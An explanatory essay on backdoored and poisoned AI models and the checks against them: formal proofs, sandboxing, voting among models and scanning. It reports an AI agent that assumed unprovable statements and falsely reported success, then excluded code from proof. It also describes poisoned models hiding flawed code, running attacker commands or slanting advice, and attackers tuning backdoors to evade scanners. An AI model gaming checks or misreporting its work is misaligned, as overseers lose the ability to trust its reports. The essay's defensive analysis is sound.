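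The replacements may also have weaknesses. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had helped find a significant weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. On November 30 the company published a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two leading schemes, ML-DSA and FN-DSA, which rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, says the attack has an advantage only for lattices with an extremely large "degree", while the standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, says that at the sizes in NIST's current standards the attack takes vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks,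 which are already impractical. The group expects improvements to the attack, though, and recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations.

That is easier for models than for most uses of signatures. Biometric Update notes in *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* that the lattice attack does not affect SLH-DSA, a standard built from hashes. The investor Nic Carter, quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, says that nobody wanted to use hash-based signatures because they are huge. But they are only about 8 to 50 kilobytes, which is negligible beside a model file of several hundred gigabytes. A developer could attach both a lattice signature and a hash-based one, so that a forger would have to break both.

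Developers can also re-sign their existing models if they still have copies they trust. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, well before the American government's deadline of December 31, 2031 for signatures on its most important systems. Hardware will take longer. The National Security Agency warns in MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* that the keys and start-up code built into a chip may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. If the scheme behind a chip's attestation reports fails, the data centre may have to replace the chip.

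## Checking a model's work instead of trusting the model

Records and attestation can show which model a service runs, but not whether that model is free of backdoors. For some tasks this doesn't matter, because the user can check the answer. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but multiplying 83 by 97 confirms the answer in seconds, even if a poisoned model found it.

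### Proofs that a small program can check

Software can be checked in a similar way. Somebody writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and then a proof that the program meets it for every possible input. A proof assistant such as Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small component called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, argues in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a kernel needs only a few thousand lines of code, so people can audit all of it. The proof can come from an AI that is huge and unreadable, because a sound kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow. De Moura lists poisoned training data among the threats this approach would counter.

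Mathematicians already rely on kernels to check proofs that nobody could read. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, in about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and announced "full confidence" in the result the next day.

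For software, the obstacle used to be the amount of work. Proving the C compiler CompCert correct took about 3 person-years, and the operating system kernel seL4 about 20, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). With AI, such proofs take far less work. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write security software, including encryption and secure messaging, and prove 49,280 statements about it. One encryption scheme took about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable version. For most of the software, though, the agents proved only that the code would not fail in certain ways while running, such as by reading outside an array, and not that it computed the right result.

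Claude has also converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, another Claude agent ran 105 million automatically generated tests on this version. It found no memory errors in the Lean code, but it found one bug in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about, and another in the software that runs every Lean program.

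The second bug shows that a user of a proved program has to trust more than the kernel and the specification. The program also depends on a compiler, supporting software and a chip, and Thompson's attack corrupted the compiler. Researchers are extending proofs to these layers. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Claude Code wrote the proof for one stage of a compiler. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a way to verify an operating system kernel down to the behaviour of the processor. Whole projects are harder to verify than single functions, and *Vero* (2026), a test built from 43 multi-part programs, found in August that agents still fell short.

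### What a specification leaves out

A proof guarantees only what the specification states. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. Suppose the specification requires only that

result ≥ 0.

A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, and a checker will accept the proof that it does. But for the list [5, 3, 7], the program returns 0 instead of the largest number, 7. Requiring the result to be at least as large as every number in the list rules out 0 here but still allows 1,000. The specification also has to require that the result is in the list.

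The zlib theorem has the same kind of gap, because a program that left the data at its original size could satisfy it. People would soon notice that in a compression library, but missing requirements are less obvious in a bank's software. If nobody specifies that only administrators may open a certain page, a program without that check can still satisfy every theorem.

Vempaty and colleagues found that a high verification rate can be weak evidence that programs are correct. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a standard set of 164 problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no statement of what the result should be. The researchers' own system requires such a statement, but 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of problems and 14.8% on another failed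 hidden tests.

Philipp's agents made a similar mistake when they swapped two fields in the calculation of encryption keys for SSH, a standard way to log in to remote computers. Every proof passed because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The error showed up when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with OpenSSH, an independently written program. A saboteur would choose a flaw that this exchange couldn't reveal, such as predictable random numbers, and Philipp's proofs don't cover the source of random numbers.

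The model that writes the code should therefore not make the final decision on the specification. One of Philipp's agents, unable to prove some statements, told the prover to assume them and then reported success. After he forbade this, the agents started excluding parts of the code from the proof. A poisoned model could do the same on purpose, so a person has to review the specification and any exclusions. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that this kind of work is now the bottleneck because proofs have become much easier to produce.

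An existing program can sometimes serve as the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents write a faster version of a program and prove that it is equivalent to the old one. A model could not change any behaviour the proof covers, but the faster version would keep any flaws the old program had.

### Fooling the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it, although de Moura had written in February that "a proof cannot be gamed." *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that Nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted the disproof.

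Hindustan Times reasonably points out that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another written in a different language. Checking a proof with both kernels protects against accidents, but Kumar's forged proof used one bug in Lean and an unrelated one in Nanoda, according to the release notes from Lean (2026). A skilled poisoned model could look for such pairs too. Brossard quotes de Moura's comment on the affair: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

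A user can also trust too much by accident. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, so the user has to trust the compiler too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a fault in that code to produce a bogus proof that appeared on screen with check marks. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included the extra one, but a user had to check the list to see it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends several tests before anyone relies on Lean code written by AI, and notes that nobody had yet run them systematically on the hundreds of mathematics papers OpenAI released in October.

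Even so, a faulty kernel is a much smaller problem than a poisoned model, because nobody can repair a model's weights the way De Moura repaired the kernel. He submitted a fix on the day he received the report, and anyone can run old proofs through the corrected kernel.

### Limits on what an agent can do

Most work that people give to agents comes without a proof, so operators also limit the damage an agent can do. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that repairs a website's layout doesn't need access to the customer database. Operators can also isolate the agent by running it on a separate or simulated machine with few connections to anything else. They can require a person's approval for dangerous commands, keep logs where the agent can't alter them, and back up files so they can undo changes.

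These limits are well suited to stopping the backdoor that makes an agent download and run an attacker's program. Hu and colleagues had an AI judge examine the commands their poisoned agents produced in response to the ordinary trigger, and it judged that 98.5% would work. These commands would fail on a machine that can connect only to a short list of approved addresses. An agent also can't send passwords to a stranger if the operator never gave it any. Neither measure requires knowing the trigger, or even that the model has a backdoor.

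Human approval is a weaker check because people tire of reading. De Moura quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on working with coding agents: "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore." (A diff is a list of the changes to a file.) In *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) proposes having software do the checking instead and block any action it can't prove safe under the company's written rules, such as a rule against sending customer records outside the company. This would work better than the filters many operators use now, which ACM Queue criticises for raising false alarms by matching forbidden words. But the rules, like any specification, cover only what someone thought to write down.

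Rollback has limits too. It restores a deleted file, but it can't recall an email or make a stolen password secret again.

None of this does much against a subtle flaw in code the agent was supposed to deliver. The extra line that Mada's poisoned models added to their Linux kernel repairs was typically about four lines into the function, where it looked like a leftover from debugging. An agent would need permission to edit the file because that was its task. The edit would look ordinary in the log, and nobody would roll it back without knowing it was bad. If the line had been malicious, it would have done its damage later, on other people's computers, with the kernel's full access to them. Applying least privilege to the finished program would help in many cases, but not with an operating system kernel, which needs nearly complete control of the machine.

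Bad advice gets past these limits even more easily. A medical chatbot may have access only to the conversation, but if it recommends the wrong dose, the patient or doctor carries out the harmful action.

### Asking several models

A user can also give the same task to several models and compare the results. Suppose each of three models has an independent 1% chance of being poisoned. The chance that at least two are poisoned is

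3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

In practice a majority vote would fail even less often, because two poisoned models would also have to give the same wrong answer to the same question. But if all three models inherit their poison from one source, which has a 1% chance of being poisoned, the chance that at least two are poisoned is also 1%, more than 30 times as high as if their risks were independent. If only a tenth of each model's risk comes from a common source, that chance is about 0.12%, four times the independent figure.

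In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all of them on a million random cases. The versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

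The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson concluded that comparing programs may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used five coding products, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of these programs failed, compared with 115 expected. Many of the programs drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which can be a different circle. Changing the language or the product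 did not eliminate the shared failures.

Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. More than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times but could be outvoted by two better ones. This is encouraging, because a lone poisoned model would be the same kind of outlier. Comparing programs while they are in use can also expose a flaw that testers missed because they never thought of the secret input that activates it. When an attacker sends that input, the flawed program disagrees with the others.

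Instead of taking a vote among models, a user can stop whenever they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs controlled the wing flaps and the system disconnected if they disagreed, and a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red in the same situation. If three models have to agree before anything happens, an attacker needs to have poisoned all of them. If each model has an independent 1% risk of being poisoned, the chance that all three are is one in a million, but if the risk comes from a single source they share, it is still 1%. Requiring agreement also causes more interruptions, since unpoisoned models disagree too.

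Language models also share many errors when they answer questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with usually 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

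Poisoning didn't cause these errors, so they don't show how often models would be poisoned together. A falsehood planted in only one model might stand out more if the others usually agree. But shared errors may mean the models learned from the same material, and so could have picked up the same poison. Users can't always find out whether models have a common source. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any direct connection between them. The study also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so choosing the three best models may mean choosing three similar ones.

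Testing a few models can't settle whether they fail independently, either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence when a system must almost never fail, because joint failures would be too rare to count. The 0.03% assumes independence, so it is a best case.

### Work that has no cheap check

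Some answers are hard to check because the truth comes out too late. A company that follows a model's advice to enter a new market may wait years to learn whether the advice was right, and even then it won't know how the alternative would have turned out. Asking other models helps less than it seems to, because their forecasting errors closely match.

A summary is hard to check for omissions. A lawyer who asks a model for the important passages in 10,000 pages can check every quotation in an hour, but finding an omitted passage may require reading all 10,000 pages, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

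Claims that something is absent have the same weakness. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Claude Opus 5.5 produced 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors when asked to restate a program in formal notation. A programmer can confirm a reported bug by reproducing it, but confirming that a program has no bugs requires repeating the search or obtaining a proof. A poisoned model could leave one flaw off its list.

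Other tasks have no single right answer. Philipp notes that no proof can show whether a program's screens are pleasant to use. A person can judge that by looking, but it is harder to judge which of several competent suppliers a hospital should hire. A model with a secret loyalty could recommend its beneficiary's company whenever that company was a reasonable choice, and give true reasons each time. Someone would have to compare hundreds of recommendations to see the slant, and each customer sees only a few.

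## The argument that technology could no longer be trusted

Because some important work has no cheap check, mass poisoning might leave people without good reason to rely on technology as they do now. The argument has four premises:

1. An attacker can poison models on which very many people and programs depend.
2. Nobody can reliably rule out that such a model is poisoned.
3. These models have enough access or influence to do grave harm.
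4. People would have no affordable way to check the models' work or to replace them with clean ones.

If all four are true, today's reliance on technology would no longer be justified. This could be so even if everyone happily kept using the models, because the conclusion is about whether the evidence supports that reliance, not how people behave.

### From possible to likely

The first premise has good support. A few hundred documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes, an insider could swap in altered weights, and a few companies supply most of the AI tools that programmers use. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan add in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that an attacker can poison training data and wait years before using the backdoor. By then, the web page that carried the poison may no longer exist.

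On the other hand, those few hundred documents only made models write gibberish, and the same number failed to make an agent run an attacker's command. Semgrep knew of no widely used open model that anyone had deliberately poisoned.

A more basic problem is that the mere possibility of poisoning doesn't justify distrust. Somebody can bribe a bridge inspector, but drivers are still justified in crossing bridges, because such bribes are rare and other people would probably notice the cracks. The argument therefore works only if poisoning is reasonably likely, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely it is.

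The theorems on undetectable backdoors and the audits that missed narrow secret loyalties support the second premise. But people don't demand certainty from other technology. Web browsers are worth using even though nobody can rule out a hidden flaw in them. A check can be valuable even if it only lowers the risk.

### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose 1% of models are poisoned, and a scanner flags 80% of the poisoned ones and 5% of the sound ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model is poisoned after a clean scan, by dividing the chance that a model is poisoned and passes by the chance that any model passes:

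(0.01 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%.

For a flagged model, the same rule gives

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.14, or 14%.

Among 10,000 models, the scanner would flag 80 of the 100 poisoned ones and 495 sound ones. A company that refused every flagged model would cut its risk of using a poisoned one to about a fifth of what it was, and would lose only 5% of the sound models. To recover those, it could test the flagged models again. If a second scanner with the same error rates also flagged a model, and its mistakes were independent of the first scanner's, the chance that the model was poisoned would rise to about 72%.

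Scanning doesn't help if the scanner can't detect the backdoor. The poisoned model then passes as often as a sound one, 95% of the time, and the risk after a clean scan is still 1%. An attacker with access to the scanner will keep changing the backdoor until the model passes, so a detection rate that researchers measured on their own backdoors probably overstates how often the scanner would catch a careful attacker's. If the scanner can't detect half the backdoors in use and catches 80% of the others, a clean scan lowers the risk only from 1% to about 0.6%.

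The starting figure of 1% is also a guess. If 10% of models were poisoned, a clean scan with the original scanner would leave a risk of 2.3%. A student might reasonably accept that risk for help with an essay, but a power company shouldn't accept it for software that controls the grid.

### Access and replacements

The third premise already fits many models. They write a large share of new software, and agents run commands on computers that hold their owners' passwords. Operators can limit an agent's access, but those limits don't stop a model from hiding a flaw in code it was asked to write, so the premise is hardest to deny for models that write software for others.

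Schneier and Raghavan defend a version of the fourth premise. They argue that an AI agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three, and they call this a trilemma. In their view, a smart and secure system has to check everything slowly because it can't use AI to do the checking.

Formal proof is an exception, because a small program can verify a proof even if an untrustworthy AI wrote it. The trilemma is much more convincing for work that is hard to check, such as business advice.

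Replacing the models might also be practical for only some users. A small firm could probably give up its coding agent within a week and write its software by hand. A company where AI writes three quarters of the new code may no longer employ enough programmers to do that. It could train a new model, but if the old one helped write the training data, the new one might inherit the poison, much as Thompson's compilers inherited his hidden changes.

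The conclusion is also broader than the premises support. A poisoned language model does not affect a bicycle or a pocket calculator, or a program that people wrote and tested before such models existed, unless someone later uses the model to update the program. At most, the argument applies to AI and to the things people make or run with it, which are a large and growing part of technology but not all of it.

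### One bad model among ten

Suppose ten models share the market equally, and investigators prove that exactly one has a backdoor, but nobody knows which one or what triggers it. Nine users in ten have a sound model, but none of them can justifiably rely on it as they did before, because they have the same evidence as the users of the compromised model. Switching doesn't help, since every other model also has a 10% chance of being the compromised one.

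The users can still protect themselves from the backdoor by acting only when two models agree. Only one model is poisoned, so at least one of any two is sound, and the backdoor can mislead a user only if the sound model happens to make the same mistake. This protection disappears if the investigators have proved only that *at least* one model is poisoned, because both could then be poisoned.

Scanning also works better here. If the scanner from the earlier example flags exactly one of the ten models, the chance that it has found the poisoned one is

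(0.8 × 0.95⁹) / (0.8 × 0.95⁹ + 0.2 × 9 × 0.05 × 0.95⁸) ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

The numerator is the chance that the test flags only the poisoned model. The denominator adds the chance that it misses the poisoned model and flags one sound model instead. Before, when most batches of ten would have contained no poisoned model, the same flag meant only a 14% chance of poisoning.

People's reactions may have little to do with these probabilities. Many would probably keep using the models as before, because attackers design backdoors so that a model works well in everyday use. When chatbots repeated claims from a false web page about hot dogs, Schneier on Security predicted that such systems would be widely trusted although they are "not trustworthy". Continuing would be reasonable for some users, such as someone who uses the model for recipes when the attacker is probably after government contractors.

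Other people might abandon all ten models, including the nine that are sound. An attacker could cause such a scare without poisoning anything, by announcing that one of the ten has a backdoor. The developers could not disprove the claim, since no scan can prove that a model has no backdoor. A false alarm would do harm if, for instance, hospitals switched off a sound model that had been catching doctors' mistakes.

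### Markets where buyers can't judge quality

A scare could also affect what developers choose to sell. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how a market can collapse when buyers can't tell good products from bad. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a "lemon", but a buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car on sale then gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners keep their cars.

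In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality *x* of the cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 3*x*/2, so both would gain from the sale of any car. But at a price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less will sell, and the average quality is *p*/2. To a buyer, the average car on offer is worth

3/2 × *p*/2 = 3*p*/4,

which is less than its price. Nobody buys at any price.

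Akerlof concludes that the harm from dishonesty goes beyond what cheated buyers lose, because dishonesty also drives out honest businesses. Developers who spend heavily on clean data and secure records could face a similar problem. If customers can't tell their models from less carefully built ones, these developers can't charge more and have less reason to keep spending.

The comparison is weaker for the poison itself, because Akerlof's sellers know which cars are bad, while a developer usually won't know that an outsider has poisoned its model. Akerlof shows that when buyers and sellers are equally uncertain about each car, trade continues at a price that reflects the expected quality. Fear of unknown backdoors would therefore make models less valuable but not necessarily destroy the market. His theory applies better to things a developer knows, such as how careful it has been or whether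 it has secretly slanted its own model.

Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing as remedies that markets have developed. A guarantee would make the developer pay for any harm, but the customer would have to show that the model had caused it. Brand names work because disappointed buyers stop buying, but they won't stop over a fault they never notice. Licensing seems more promising. Semgrep wants independent auditors to examine a developer's data, filters and training stages. An auditor might miss a backdoor but could still confirm that the developer had taken care.

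### SolarWinds

Attackers have already put backdoors in ordinary software that many organisations trusted. One example is Orion, a program made by the Texas company SolarWinds to monitor computer networks. According to NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, hackers whom the American government identified as Russian intelligence officers broke into the company, began with a harmless test in September 2019 and returned with a backdoor in February 2020. They swapped in their own file while the company's computers were compiling an update, after programmers had checked the source code and before the company digitally signed the finished program.

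As many as 18,000 customers downloaded the infected updates. SolarWinds estimated that the hackers then broke into about 100 companies and a dozen government agencies. Russia denied involvement.

The security company FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the attack late in 2020. A member of its security staff noticed that a colleague seemed to have two phones registered on the network and called him. The colleague said the second phone wasn't his. FireEye traced the intruder to Orion, took the program apart and found the malicious code. Two other security companies had seen suspicious activity connected with Orion months earlier but hadn't worked out the cause.

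That same month, SolarWinds issued patches that removed the malware, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. Customers also had to search their networks for logins the hackers created, because patching Orion didn't remove them. SolarWinds put its own clean-up costs at $18 million to $19 million for the first quarter of 2021 alone, according to CRN's *SolarWinds Notches 87 Percent Customer Renewal Rate Despite Hack* (2021).

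Most SolarWinds customers stayed after the attack. In that quarter 87% renewed their maintenance contracts, compared with more than 90% in earlier years, and only one had publicly announced that it was leaving. SolarWinds reported a renewal rate of 88% for 2021 and 97% for 2024. Fortune (2021) reported that quarterly revenue was down 1.9% from a year earlier, but SolarWinds reported revenue growth of 5% for 2024.

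These figures are better evidence of what customers did than of their confidence in the company, because replacing a network monitor takes a lot of work and some may have stayed despite doubts. New buyers may have been warier. CRN reports that licence revenue fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2021, but subscription revenue rose by 16%, so some buyers may have chosen subscriptions instead of licences.

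### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a small, free compression package that many versions of Linux include. Freund (2024), who is not a security researcher, describes in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* how he found a backdoor in the package. He noticed that remote logins on some test systems were using too much processing power. With the new version of XZ installed, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, because the backdoor was searching through the computer's memory each time.

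One part of the backdoor appeared only in the packaged files that people download. The rest was in the project's public source code, disguised as test data. Freund thought the person who added it was probably involved in the attack, rather than the victim of a break-in.

He published his findings on March 29, 2024, and a fix followed the same day, according to Wikipedia's *XZ Utils backdoor*. Linux distributors had mostly included the two bad versions only in pre-release software, so they could return to an older one before many people were exposed. Because few people were exposed, the incident provides little evidence of whether users would abandon a compromised program.

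### Where models differ

Freund noticed the extra work that the XZ backdoor gave the processor. A backdoor in a model's weights would not have produced that clue, because a language model normally does the same amount of calculation for each token with or without a backdoor. FireEye's clue came from what the hackers did after they got in. A poisoned agent that sent passwords to a stranger could leave similar traces, but a model that omitted a permission check from a program it wrote would not.

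Once Freund and FireEye were suspicious, they could find the malicious code and show it to others, but someone who suspected that a model had been poisoned might have only some strange answers as evidence.

However, these two cases don't make ordinary software look very safe. Both discoveries depended partly on luck, and the SolarWinds hackers were inside their victims' networks for about nine months. If such attacks typically come to light through clues like a spare phone or a half-second delay, others have probably gone unnoticed, and users had less reason to rely on ordinary software than most of them assumed.

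### Schneier's case for integrity

Computer security traditionally aims to keep data confidential, available and intact. Schneier thinks the industry has neglected the third goal, integrity. In the narrow sense, integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data. *The Age of Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) uses a broader sense, in which data must be correct from collection to deletion, so an honest error also counts as a failure. Schneier calls integrity the biggest security problem for anyone building an AI system.

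The SolarWinds attack shows why the narrow sense is not enough. SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026), a report on one of Schneier's talks, says the attack was a failure of integrity because nobody checked the update files for malicious changes. But a customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong, since the hackers had changed the program before SolarWinds signed it.

In the same talk, Schneier said of AI, "If we can't guarantee that it won't be compromised, then it can't be trusted." That is a far stricter standard than people apply to a bank. He and Raghavan write in their essay that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations." A reader posting as A Nonny Bunny replied that shops, hospitals and governments depend on unreliable people and still work pretty well.

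Schneier's own examples support the reader. He describes the early internet as an attempt to build a network that would stay available even when parts of it failed. He also lists double-entry bookkeeping and peer review as ways to protect integrity, and both rely on fallible people to catch one another's errors.

But such systems work best when their parts fail separately. Two bookkeepers are rarely bribed at the same time, while thousands of copies of a poisoned model would all respond to the same trigger. Some of Schneier's practical advice, such as authenticating data sources and giving each program only the access it needs, would limit the damage but guarantee nothing.

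He leaves open how to recover after a failure of integrity. His examples of existing safeguards include the undo button and restarting a computer, which returns it to a state known to be good. After a poisoning, a developer might have no version of its model that it knew to be good.
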